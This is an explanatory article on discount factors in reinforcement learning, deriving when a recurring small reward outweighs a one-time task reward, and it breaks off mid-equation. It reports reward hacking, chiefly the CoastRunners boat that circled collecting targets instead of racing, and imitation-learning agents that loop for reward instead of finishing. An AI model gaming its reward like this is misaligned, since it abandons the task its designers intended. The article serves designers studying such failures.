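# Discount factors and when small recurring rewards outweigh a one-time task reward

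## Rewards, discounting and the effective horizon

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. When adding up future rewards, most agents multiply each one by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The closer γ is to 1, the more a small reward can be worth if the agent can collect it repeatedly, and the total can exceed the value of the one-time reward for finishing the task the designer intended.

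*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known case of an agent that kept collecting rewards and never finished its task. The agent was trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

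The boat example is old but still widely used. DeepMind (2020) retold it as a case where a shaping reward (an extra reward meant to help the agent along) changed which behaviour was best, and Laidlaw (2025) opened a talk with it, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*. It is weaker evidence about discounting than its fame suggests, because Clark and Amodei did not report the discount factor and the score they compared is an undiscounted sum of points. Circling scored higher than racing on that measure, which shows that a recurring reward can win out but leaves open how much γ contributed.

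### The discounted return

At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation that includes whatever affects what happens next. For the boat, this would be its position and speed, its rivals' positions and speeds, and which targets are standing. The agent takes an action, such as steering left, and a new state and a reward follow. A policy is the rule that links states to actions, and the agent learns by changing it. Many tasks come in episodes, which are separate runs that end at a finish line or when time runs out. A task with no natural end, such as regulating a chemical plant, is called a continuing task.

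The return is the total that the agent's training tries to make large. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards on the coming steps, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ = 1 all rewards count alike.

Suppose the agent can collect the same reward r at every step indefinitely. It will face the same situation one step from now, so its discounted return G satisfies G = r + γG, which gives G = r/(1−γ). A reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A task reward R, which the agent gets only once, is worth R if it arrives immediately and less if it is delayed. The crossover discount factor is the value of γ at which the two returns are equal.

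A time limit caps the total value of a recurring reward. A reward of r per step over N steps is worth r(1−γᴺ)/(1−γ), or rN when γ = 1. In a 1,000-step episode, a reward of 1 per step is worth about 100 at γ = 0.99, 632 at γ = 0.999 and 1,000 without discounting. The limit makes almost no difference at γ = 0.99 because discounting already removes nearly all the value of rewards after step 1,000.

### How far ahead the agent looks

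The effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that matter at a given γ. The usual rule of thumb is 1/(1−γ), which Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) use in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this quantity the quasi-horizon and reserves "effective horizon" for a half-life, ln(1/2)/ln γ, the number of steps that hold half of the total weight. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the effective horizon more strictly as the smallest number of steps that leaves at most a fraction ε of the weight outside. For ordinary discounting, this is ln ε/ln γ, rounded up.

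| Measure of horizon, in steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1−γ) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Half-life | 6.6 | 69 | 693 |
| All but 5% of the weight (ε = 0.05) | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| All but 1% of the weight (ε = 0.01) | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |

The share of the total weight that lies more than h steps ahead is γʰ, and these measures differ only in how large a share they leave out. The half-life leaves out half, and the rule of thumb 1/(1−γ) leaves out about 37 percent at γ = 0.99, which is still a large share. Claims that an agent with γ = 0.99 "looks 100 steps ahead" or 300 may therefore both be right, because they leave out different shares.

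Rewards beyond the effective horizon still have some value. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes the effective horizon as the distance beyond which the agent neglects rewards, which is fair for rewards of similar size. But at γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 4.9 percent of its value, so a task reward of 100 at that distance is worth about 4.9 now, more than a single immediate reward of 1. However, the task reward has to compete with a reward of 1 at every step, and that whole stream is worth 100 now.

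The horizon an agent needs depends on the task. Hutter remarks that every horizon is too short for some task: five moves of foresight are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A designer who wants the agent to reach a distant goal therefore has a reason to raise γ, but this also increases the value of any rewards the agent can collect along the way.

### Why discount at all

People give three reasons for discounting, and how freely the designer can change γ depends on which one applies.

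Earlier rewards may be better than later ones. Money is the standard example. At 5 percent interest, a sum due in a year is worth 1/1.05 of the same sum today, so γ is about 0.952 per year. Fedus and colleagues trace the discounted-utility model to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937. If this is why rewards are discounted, γ describes what somebody wants, and a designer who lowers it to stop an agent from circling has changed the objective rather than helped the agent pursue it. If circling yields the higher discounted return at the true γ, the designer needs to correct the size of the rewards.

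A constant γ may not describe anyone's preferences well. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on rewards for robot manipulation, derives it from the condition that an extra delay always reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction, however long the reward is already delayed. If D(t) is the weight on a reward at delay t, this means D(t+s) = D(t)D(s). The only continuous solutions have the form D(t) = e^(−λt), which is the same as multiplying by a constant γ at every step. Humans do not seem to meet the condition. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now but would prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. Weights of the form 1/(1+kt), known as hyperbolic discounting, fit such choices better, and Fedus and colleagues cite similar findings for monkeys, rats and pigeons. Hyperbolic weights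 add up to infinity, so with no time limit any recurring reward, however small, would outweigh any one-time task reward.

Another reason is that the agent may not be around to collect. If at every step there is a chance 1−γ that something stops it for good, then a reward k steps away arrives with probability γᵏ, and multiplying by γᵏ gives its expected value. Fedus and colleagues, building on work by Peter Sozou in 1998, show that a known and constant risk leads to exactly this kind of discounting. The horizon measures also get a concrete meaning: 1/(1−γ) is the average number of rewards that the agent lives to collect, and the half-life is roughly its median lifetime. (Uncertainty about the size of the risk brings the hyperbolic shape back. If the risk follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1+kt).)

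On this reading, γ is a property of the environment that the designer measures rather than chooses. The designer can change it by changing the actual risk, for example by making the robot's battery more reliable. A designer can also count the risk twice. If a simulator already ends each run with probability 0.01 per step, and the designer adds a discount factor of 0.99 to represent the same risk, the combined factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The effective horizon is then about 50 steps when it should be 100.

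The remaining reason is mathematical convenience. In a continuing task the undiscounted sum of rewards may be infinite, and two policies with infinite returns are hard to rank. Leike introduces discounting to avoid this problem. The main alternative is to rank policies by average reward, the reward per step over an unlimited run. Discounting also makes values easier to compute. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the standard argument for value iteration. This method starts with a guess at the value of every state, then repeatedly recalculates each value as the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. If rewards are bounded, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the right values. Cutting the error to a twentieth takes at most 29 passes at γ = 0.9 but may take 299 at γ = 0.99.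 These figures match the ε = 0.05 row above, so the computation needed grows with the horizon.

Neither benefit is needed when every episode is sure to end. Lee notes that a finite task may use γ = 1. If a designer discounts such a task anyway to make learning faster or steadier, γ is a setting of the method. The designer may then change it freely, as long as they judge the resulting behaviour by the original goal.

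Practitioners mostly follow this last view. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a large experimental comparison of design choices, lists the discount factor among the most important settings and recommends tuning it for each environment, starting from 0.99. Performance in its tests depended heavily on γ, though 0.99 did reasonably well in every environment. A value chosen this way doesn't reflect anyone's patience or any risk of being stopped, so there is no principled objection to changing it. But Lee calls the discount factor part of the objective, which is also correct in the sense that training aims to maximize the return computed with γ, whatever the reason for choosing it. A different γ can make a different policy the best one, so someone tuning it can change, without noticing, whether the best policy finishes the task.

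### A discount factor needs a step length

The effective horizon in real time depends on how long each step lasts as well as on γ. A robot controller that acts every 5 milliseconds takes 200 steps a second. At γ = 0.99 per step, a reward one second away has a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134, and the horizon 1/(1−γ) of 100 steps is half a second. If each step lasts a minute, the same γ gives a horizon of 100 minutes.

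To discount rewards at the same rate in real time, γ has to move toward one as steps get shorter. The formula in *Robo-Dopamine* is γ = e^(−λh), where λ is the discount rate and h is the length of a step. Holme and colleagues, who trained controllers for a simulated detonation engine at several intervals between actions, set γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the length of a step and T is the horizon they wanted in physical time. When λ = 1/T, the two formulas give nearly the same γ for short steps. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) includes an example in which the task is to swing a pendulum upright within ten seconds. Its discount factors are 0.99 for steps of 50 milliseconds, 0.998 for 10 milliseconds and 0.9996 for 2 milliseconds, all of which correspond to a horizon of five seconds.

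When the step length changes, the rewards need rescaling as well as γ. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) raises γ to the power of the step length to avoid "unfair shortsightedness", and in one of its set-ups also multiplies each reward by the step length. Leaving out either correction favours the recurring reward. Suppose an agent can collect r at every step or earn a task reward three seconds from now, and the designer shortens the steps from 50 milliseconds to 2. If γ goes from 0.99 to 0.9996 but r is unchanged, the task reward still keeps about 55 percent of its value, while the value of the recurring reward rises from 100r to 2,500r. If γ stays at 0.99, the recurring reward is still worth 100r, but the task reward is now 1,500 steps away and keeps only about three ten-millionths of its value.

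Rescaling γ preserves the agent's objective in real time but doesn't guarantee that the agent learns well. *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (2023) tested this on a reaching task with the SAC algorithm. At a step of 16 milliseconds, the best discount factor was about 0.851, which gives a horizon of about a tenth of a second. For other step lengths, keeping that value and rescaling it in proportion to time both did significantly better than the customary 0.99. Rescaling helped when steps were shorter than 16 milliseconds and hurt when they were longer, probably because the rescaled value becomes very low for long steps. At 64 milliseconds, the formula gives 0.851⁴, or about 0.52, which is a horizon of about two steps.

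## Calculating when a recurring reward overtakes the task reward

An agent that has learned the value of each option correctly will choose the one with the larger discounted return. A recurring reward of r per step is worth r/(1−γ) if it never stops. The value of pursuing the task depends on how many steps away the task reward R is, and on how much of the recurring reward the agent collects during the task and afterwards. Most of the examples below use r = 1 and R = 100.

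### When finishing ends the recurring reward

Suppose the agent can finish on its next action, which pays R immediately and ends the episode. Finishing is better if R > r/(1−γ), or equivalently γ < 1 − r/R. The crossover discount factor is therefore 1 − r/R, or 0.99 with these numbers. At the crossover, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) equals R/r, or 100 steps.

The same formula follows from comparing what the agent gains and loses by waiting. If it delays finishing by one step, it gains r but receives γR instead of R, a loss of (1−γ)R. With R = 100 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 1 point. If the gain is larger than the loss, the same is true at every later step, so the agent never finishes. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive a rule of this form for decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, in which waiting is worthwhile as long as the reward grows proportionally faster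 than discounting shrinks it. Here, each step of waiting adds a fraction r/R of the task reward, and discounting removes a fraction 1−γ.

Without discounting (γ = 1), delay doesn't reduce a reward's value. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that any loop with a positive net reward then has an infinite return, so no finite reward for reaching the goal is large enough. They call this the positive circuits problem, and it can also occur with discounting. In their example, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, so heading to the goal must return more than that to be the better choice.

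### The window of discount factors for a distant task

Now put the task reward d steps away, and suppose the agent collects nothing on the way there. Going for the task is worth γᵈR, so it is better than staying only if

γᵈ(1−γ) > r/R.

The left side is zero at γ = 0 and at γ = 1, with a single peak in between. Its derivative is γᵈ⁻¹[d − (d+1)γ], so the peak is at γ = d/(d+1), where the effective horizon is d+1 steps. The peak's height is (d/(d+1))ᵈ/(d+1), or roughly 1/(e(d+1)). The task can therefore be worth more only inside a window of discount factors around d/(d+1), and this window exists only if R is more than about e(d+1) times r.

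With the task 9 steps away, completing it is worth more than staying when γ is between about 0.68 and 0.989. The ratio of the task's value to the value of staying is highest at γ = 0.9, where the task is worth 38.7 and staying is worth 10. At γ = 0.5, the task is worth only 0.2, because its 100 points are halved nine times, and staying is worth 2. At γ = 0.99, the task is worth 91 and staying is worth 100.

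| Steps to the task (d) | Most favourable γ for the task | R must exceed (r = 1) | Window when R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | below 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.010 to 0.990 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 25.8 | 0.68 to 0.989 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 55.7 | 0.885 to 0.987 |
| 36 | 0.973 | 99.2 | 0.970 to 0.976 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 270.5 | none |

As the distance grows, the lower edge of the window rises quickly while the upper edge barely moves. At 37 steps, the window has closed. At 99 steps, even the most favourable discount factor makes the task worth only 37, compared with 100 for staying. Raising R to 1,000 opens a window at that distance from about 0.965 to 0.9989.

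Agents commonly ignore a distant goal and stay where they are, collecting r. This looks the same whether γ is below the window or above it, so a designer can't tell the cause from the behavior alone and may well respond by raising γ. That helps if γ was below the window but makes the problem worse if it was above.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small example in which one option is better only within a window of discount factors, though it has no recurring reward. At a fork, the left branch gives 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, which is worth 50γ − 50γ² = 50γ(1−γ). The right branch is better when γ(1−γ) > 0.2, the same inequality as for a task one step away with R = 5r. This holds for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72, and in the paper's table of ten discount factors, the right branch is better from 0.3 to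 0.7. In a second fork, the right branch gives a single delayed reward worth 200γ⁴. This equals the immediate 10 only at γ ≈ 0.47, and the right branch is better at every higher γ.

There is a quick way to tell how many crossovers to expect. Write out, step by step, the reward from finishing minus the reward from staying. For the distant task, this difference is −r for d steps, then R−r, then −r forever, so its sign changes twice. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of sign changes is the largest possible number of crossovers. The jackpot fork has one sign change and one crossover. (Investors meet the same problem when a project's cash flow changes sign more than once, because the project can then have several internal rates of return.)

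Longer reward sequences can produce more crossovers. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) constructs rewards for which two actions swap rank at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The number of swaps is finite if the task has finitely many states and actions. Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, restate the known result that the range of γ then splits into finitely many intervals, each with a fixed set of optimal policies. After the last swap, the ranking stays the same as γ approaches 1, which is the idea behind the Blackwell discount factor. But finding the same behaviour at two values of γ is weak evidence of the behaviour between them.

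### When the agent also collects on the way

The window has a lower edge only because the agent gives up r while it travels. Suppose instead that it earns r at every step until it finishes. Going for the task is then worth r(1−γᵈ)/(1−γ) + γᵈR, and staying is still worth r/(1−γ). The difference is

γᵈ[R − r/(1−γ)].

The factor γᵈ is always positive, so the sign depends only on the bracket. The task is better if R > r/(1−γ), as it was for an agent one action from the end, and the crossover is 0.99 at any distance. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) builds this inequality into a method for choosing reward sizes and explains that the goal has to be more appealing than wandering forever among ordinary states.

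Distance still affects how much the agent stands to gain. At γ = 0.95 and d = 99, going for the task is worth about 20.5 and staying is worth 20. The task is better by only 2.5 percent, so a small error in the agent's estimates could hide the difference. If the agent had to give up r on the way, going for the task would be worth 0.6, compared with 20 for staying.

Two papers on imitation learning analyze this arrangement. In the methods they study, the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, and a second network, called the discriminator, rewards it for actions that look like the expert's. One common form of this reward is never negative and stops when the agent finishes the task. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, assume an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of r for the expert's action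 and 0 for any other. The agent can copy the expert until one step before the end, then alternate a wrong action with a right one forever. At that point finishing yields r, while looping yields γr + γ³r + γ⁵r + …, which adds up to γr/(1−γ²). Looping is at least as good once γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ ≥ about 0.618, regardless of the length of the expert's path.

The crossover is so low because the finishing step gives no more reward than any other correct step. If it gave 100 times as much, the crossover would be about 0.995. That is higher than the 0.99 for a loop that gives a reward at every step, because this loop gives one only every other step.

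*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compares going straight to the goal with doing one extra lap first. The expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. The lap returns from the second state to the first, which earns about nothing, and then goes forward again, which earns r. The lap earns more than finishing immediately if r is more than (1−γ²)/γ times the reward for the finishing step, or about 2 percent of it at γ = 0.99. In the paper's example, a fully trained discriminator would give about 0.3 for the forward step and 0.477 for the finishing step, a ratio of 63 percent, which is far above that threshold. By the same inequality, the agent would copy the expert only if γ were below about 0.73. The paper says that the discount factors that work depend "heavily on the task MDP" (the formal description of the task's states, actions and rewards),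 and the difference between the two crossovers, 0.618 and 0.73, is consistent with this.

All of this assumes that the agent earns a reward by staying. If staying has a cost at every step, raising γ can favor the goal instead. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, describe a robot on a line of six positions numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at position 5. Acting at position x has a cost of x+1, so without discounting the trip from 0 has a total cost of 1+2+3+4+5 = 15, while waiting at 0 has a cost of 1 per step forever. With discounting, waiting has the lower total cost until γ reaches about 0.916, because the robot can put off the higher-cost steps. Above that value, up to 1, going to the goal is better. Keeping γ as high as possible therefore suits tasks in which delay has a cost, but can be exactly wrong when the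 agent earns a reward by delaying.

### When the recurring reward continues after the task

Finishing doesn't always end the recurring reward. A robot that earns a little at each step for watching over a room might leave to deliver a parcel and then come back. If it forgoes r for d steps, collects R and then resumes, the trip is worthwhile when

γᵈR > r(1−γᵈ)/(1−γ).

The right side is r(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻¹), the value of the payments the robot misses. As γ approaches one, the condition becomes R > r·d. With R = 100 and a trip of 9 steps, the trip is better at every γ above about 0.68. There is no upper edge, because everything the robot gives up comes before R arrives. If the trip takes 99 steps, the robot gives up 99 points to gain 100, and γ has to exceed about 0.9998 before the trip pays. At γ = 0.99 the parcel is worth 37 and the missed payments are worth 63. (If the robot keeps earning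 r during the trip as well, the delivery costs it nothing and is worthwhile at any γ above zero.)

Many tasks also repeat. Suppose the agent can earn R on the last step of every round of L steps, but only by giving up r on every step. Its return from the task is γᴸ⁻¹R/(1−γᴸ), compared with r/(1−γ) from the side reward. When γ is near 1, the task gives the higher return if its average reward per step, R/L, is greater than r. A task worth 100 that takes ten steps yields 10 per step, so a side reward of 1 per step cannot overtake it however close γ gets to 1.

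The next table shows the value of each arrangement for r = 1 and R = 100. The task reward is 9 steps away, and the repeating task gives its reward on every tenth step.

| What the agent does | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and collects r forever | 2.0 | 10.0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gives up r, finishes, and everything stops | 0.2 | 38.7 | 91 | 99 |
| Collects r on the way, finishes, and everything stops | 2.2 | 44.9 | 100 | 108 |
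| Gives up r, finishes, then collects r again | 0.2 | 42.6 | 183 | 1,090 |
| Gives up r and repeats the task forever | 0.2 | 59.5 | 955 | 9,955 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent should do the task in all four arrangements. At γ = 0.999, the task is worth from 99 to 9,955, and the agent should stay only if finishing ends the recurring reward. What happens after the task therefore matters at least as much as γ, and a designer can often change it, for example by starting a new round as soon as the agent finishes. But the return that the agent maximizes must include the new round. If training software resets the environment but treats each episode as a separate problem, the agent gets no credit for later rounds, and finishing still ends its rewards.

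Georgiev and colleagues analyze this kind of repeating task. Their robot jumps back to the start and receives a bonus each time it reaches the goal, and they score it by its average cost per step over an unlimited run. They prove that the intended route is optimal only if the bonus covers the difference between the cost of the route and the cost of spending the same number of steps in the lowest-cost loop that avoids the goal. If the route has zero cost and the loop gives a reward of r per step, this is again the condition R > rL.

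Too large a bonus can cause a different problem, because a robot that receives it every round can earn more by shortening the rounds. Suppose one route takes 10 steps and carries a penalty of 10, while a shortcut takes 8 steps and carries a penalty of 20. With a bonus of 50, the longer route earns 4 per step and the shortcut 3.75. With a bonus of 100, they earn 9 and 10. The robot switches to the shortcut once the bonus exceeds 60, even though the penalty per trip is twice as large.

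### Time limits

In an episode of T steps with no discounting, an agent that stays to collect the recurring reward r at every step earns rT. If it can finish the task immediately for a reward of R, it should do so when R > rT. If finishing takes d steps and the agent collects r during them, it should finish when R > r(T−d). With a recurring reward of 1 point per step, the task reward must be above about 1,000 to outweigh staying in a 1,000-step episode, but 100 points is more than enough in a 50-step episode.

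Discounting only lowers the value of staying, so if the episode lasts fewer than 100 steps, an immediate reward of 100 is better at every discount factor, including γ = 1. If the episode lasts 200 steps, staying is better when γ is above about 0.992.

An agent that knows how much time is left can often get both rewards by collecting r until there is just enough time to finish the task, and then finishing it. This beats collecting r to the end as long as R is more than the recurring reward the agent gives up while finishing. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows why knowing the time matters, using a two-state problem. The agent can stay put for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap where it loses 1 per step until time runs out. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell how much time is left does best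 by never jumping. Pardo and colleagues also trained agents on simulated movement tasks at γ = 1, and one without information about the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive.

Without a deadline, an agent can put off a task forever. In Hutter's example, a one-time reward is worth (k−1)/k if the agent claims it at step k, so its value rises slowly toward 1. An agent that lives for m steps and doesn't discount should claim it at step m. If the agent's lifetime has no limit, waiting another step always increases the reward, so the agent never claims it and gets nothing.

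The calculation also depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues distinguish limits that end the task from limits that only interrupt training to restart the agent elsewhere. For the second kind, they recommend that the learning algorithm add the estimated value of the state where the episode was cut off, as if the run had continued. Suppose γ = 0.999, r = 1 and training episodes last 200 steps. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending, it values staying at 181. If it adds the remaining value, the total is 1,000. When the reward for finishing is 500, an agent trained the first way finishes and one trained the second way stays. Staying is the correct solution to the second agent's task, but it could surprise a designer who fixed the handling of time limits without rechecking the reward sizes.

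### Side rewards that are unreliable or run out

If the side reward r appears at each step with probability p, independently of earlier steps, its average per step is pr, and the formulas hold with pr in place of r. For example, a side reward of 1 that appears on average one step in ten equals an immediate task reward of 100 in value when γ = 0.999.

A side reward is much less likely to outweigh the task reward if it may vanish permanently. If it survives each step with probability q, it has a qᵏ chance of remaining after k steps, and the stream is worth r/(1−γq). With a 1 percent chance of vanishing per step, a reward of 1 is worth 91 at γ = 0.999 and never more than 100, so an immediate task reward of 100 stays ahead for every γ below one. Tannira and Bettencourt include the chance that a reward spoils in the discount rate, alongside the risk to the agent itself. These risks affect the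 comparison differently, because a risk to the agent reduces both returns, while a risk to only one reward, including the task reward, favours the other.

A side reward that runs out after K payments usually delays the task rather than displacing it. The agent can collect all K payments first and then set off for a task d steps away. Compared with setting off immediately, this changes its return by

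(1−γᴷ)[r/(1−γ) − γᵈR].

The expression in brackets is the same comparison as for an endless stream, so the crossovers are unchanged. But an agent that would have looped forever now reaches the task reward K steps late, provided the episode has time left. In the boat-racing game, the targets reappeared after the boat hit them, which made the loop permanent.

An agent may also have to give up some reward before it can collect a recurring one. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) discusses agents that trace nerve fibres in brain scans, moving through white matter until they reach grey matter, where the path ends. An agent may loop inside the white matter to keep collecting reward, but turning off the fibre lowers its reward for a while. If the agent loses c immediately and earns r per step from the next step on, the detour beats an immediate R when γr/(1−γ) > R +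 c. With c = 100, the crossover rises from about 0.990 to 0.995. The paper hypothesizes that this temporary loss may explain why tuning selected discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85 for most of its agents, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. Earlier work on the same problem had favoured higher values.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas identify which behaviour has the higher return, but an agent may not learn that behaviour. It has to reach the task reward at least once before it can value it. A side reward close to the start is much easier to discover, so an agent can settle into a loop even at a discount factor inside the window. Loops also occur in methods that have no discount factor. Mahadevan's *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* tested R-learning, which maximizes reward per step, and found that it was quite sensitive to how the agent explored and could fall into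 suboptimal loops. A loop is therefore not enough evidence to conclude that γ was too high.

Errors in the learned values can also change the agent's choice, most easily near a crossover, where the two returns are almost equal. The number of steps to the task is also uncertain while the agent is still learning. A route that will eventually take 9 steps may take 60 early in training. With r = 1 and R = 100, no discount factor makes a task 60 steps away worth more than the recurring reward if the agent earns nothing on the way.

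The hardest number to supply is r. In imitation learning, the discriminator sets r, and it changes during training. When people give the rewards, r depends on how generous they are. Even when the designer writes the reward function, r is hard to determine because it is the average reward per step of the best loop anywhere in the environment, which nobody may have noticed. For example, if R = 100 and the designer knows only of a loop that gives 1 per step, they will calculate a crossover at a discount factor of 0.99. An overlooked loop that gives 5 per step lowers the crossover to 0.95.

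## What theorems say as the discount factor approaches one

In a finite task, the ranking of the agent's options changes at only finitely many values of the discount factor γ, so it stays the same once γ is close enough to 1. Theorems about this limit establish which option then ranks highest and how close to 1 γ must be.

### Average reward

The average reward of a policy, or its gain, is the reward per step over an unlimited run:

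g = lim (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T as T grows without limit.

If chance affects the rewards, the formula uses their expected values. An agent that stays and collects r at every step has a gain of r. An agent that finishes the task, receives R and gets nothing afterwards averages R/T over T steps, which approaches zero as T grows. With R = 100, the average is 1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. With a larger R, the average takes longer to get close to zero, but the limit is the same. Hutter notes that no finite initial stretch of rewards affects the limiting average, and a one-time reward always falls within such a stretch.

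This makes average reward a poor guide for tasks that end. To treat such a task as endless, researchers usually add a final state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that every policy then has an average reward of zero, so this measure cannot distinguish a good finish from a bad one. Their point assumes that every policy eventually reaches the final state. If the agent can stay in a loop worth r per step, the loop has a positive average reward, which is higher than that of finishing, however large R is.

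Multiplying a discounted return by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average of future rewards, which tends to the gain (the long-run average reward per step) as γ approaches 1. For an immediate task reward of 100, the weighted average is 10 at γ = 0.9, 1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.999. For a recurring reward of 1 at every step, it is 1 at every γ.

Hutter instead keeps the discounting fixed and follows the weighted average of the remaining rewards as the agent gets older. If this average and the ordinary average both converge, their limits are equal. The theorem covers any bounded reward sequence and any discount weights that never increase over time and have a finite sum. But one of the limits may not exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the ordinary average converges to 1/2, while the discounted average keeps switching between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ), or 0.526 and 0.474 at γ = 0.9.

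Those two numbers average exactly 1/2, which follows from a general result. Suppose a designer scores a policy by averaging its discounted return over states, weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. Dewanto and Gallagher show that this score, multiplied by 1−γ, equals the gain for every γ, so changing the discount factor cannot change how the score ranks policies. A task reward that the agent collects only once counts only in returns measured from the start. It does not affect this score, because the agent has already collected it by the time it settles into its long-run routine.

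### Gain and bias

For a policy in a finite task, the discounted return from a given state is

v(γ) = g/(1−γ) + b + e(γ),

where e(γ) tends to zero as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this expansion to a 1962 paper by the mathematician David Blackwell. The number b is the bias, the total by which the policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its own average over the whole run. An agent that collects r at every step is always exactly at its average, so its bias is zero. An agent that finishes immediately and then earns nothing has an average of zero and a bias of R.

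The table applies the expansion to the arrangements whose returns were calculated in the previous section, with r = 1, R = 100 and the task reward 9 steps away.

| What the agent does | Gain | Bias | Gain/(1−γ) + bias at γ = 0.999 | Exact return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and collects r forever | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gives up r, finishes, and everything stops | 0 | 100 | 100 | 99.1 |
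| Collects r on the way, finishes, and everything stops | 0 | 109 | 109 | 108.1 |
| Gives up r, finishes, then collects r again | 1 | 91 | 1,091 | 1,090.1 |
| Gives up r and repeats the task every 10 steps | 10 | −45 | 9,955 | 9,955 |

The bias of 91 is the task reward minus the nine recurring rewards the agent misses on the way. The repeating task has a negative bias because its reward arrives only at the end of each round. During a round, the agent falls behind a steady 10 per step by up to 90 points, then catches up on the last step, so it is 45 points behind on average.

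When finishing ends the recurring reward, the two options have different gains. The term g/(1−γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the bias stays the same, so the option with the higher gain has the higher value once γ is close enough to 1. The task reward appears only in the bias, so making it larger moves the crossover closer to 1 but can't remove it.

When the recurring reward continues either way, both options have a gain of r, so the terms r/(1−γ) cancel. The comparison then depends on the bias, which includes the full task reward, and this gives the condition R > rd from the previous section. Average reward alone would rank the two options equally, however large the task reward.

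Options can also tie on both gain and bias. If R = 9 and taking the trip means missing nine payments of 1, both biases are zero. Staying is still better at every γ below 1, because the missed payments would have arrived before the task reward. At γ = 0.99, those payments are worth 8.65 and the task reward 8.22. This difference comes from e(γ), which can itself be expanded in increasing powers of (1−γ)/γ.

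In 1969 Arthur Veinott turned these tie-breaks into a family of criteria called sensitive optimality. The first compares gains, the second compares biases among policies with the best gain, and each later one compares a further term. In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) note that the first n terms are always enough to settle the ranking in a task with n states. They also prove that, for rewards of fixed size, a number of terms proportional to √n is enough if the task is deterministic, meaning that chance doesn't affect what follows an action.

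Undiscounted episodic tasks fit the same scheme. When every policy eventually reaches a final state with no further reward, all gains are zero and the bias equals the total reward, so setting γ = 1 ranks policies by bias. If the environment also contains a loop with a positive reward, the total reward from the loop is infinite and policies are compared first by gain.

### Blackwell-optimal policies

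A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has one. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* sets out the proof in two steps.

The first step shows that two policies can swap rank only finitely often. For a fixed policy, let v be the list of discounted returns from each state, r the list of expected immediate rewards, and P the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each return is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state, so

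v = r + γPv, or (I − γP)v = r,

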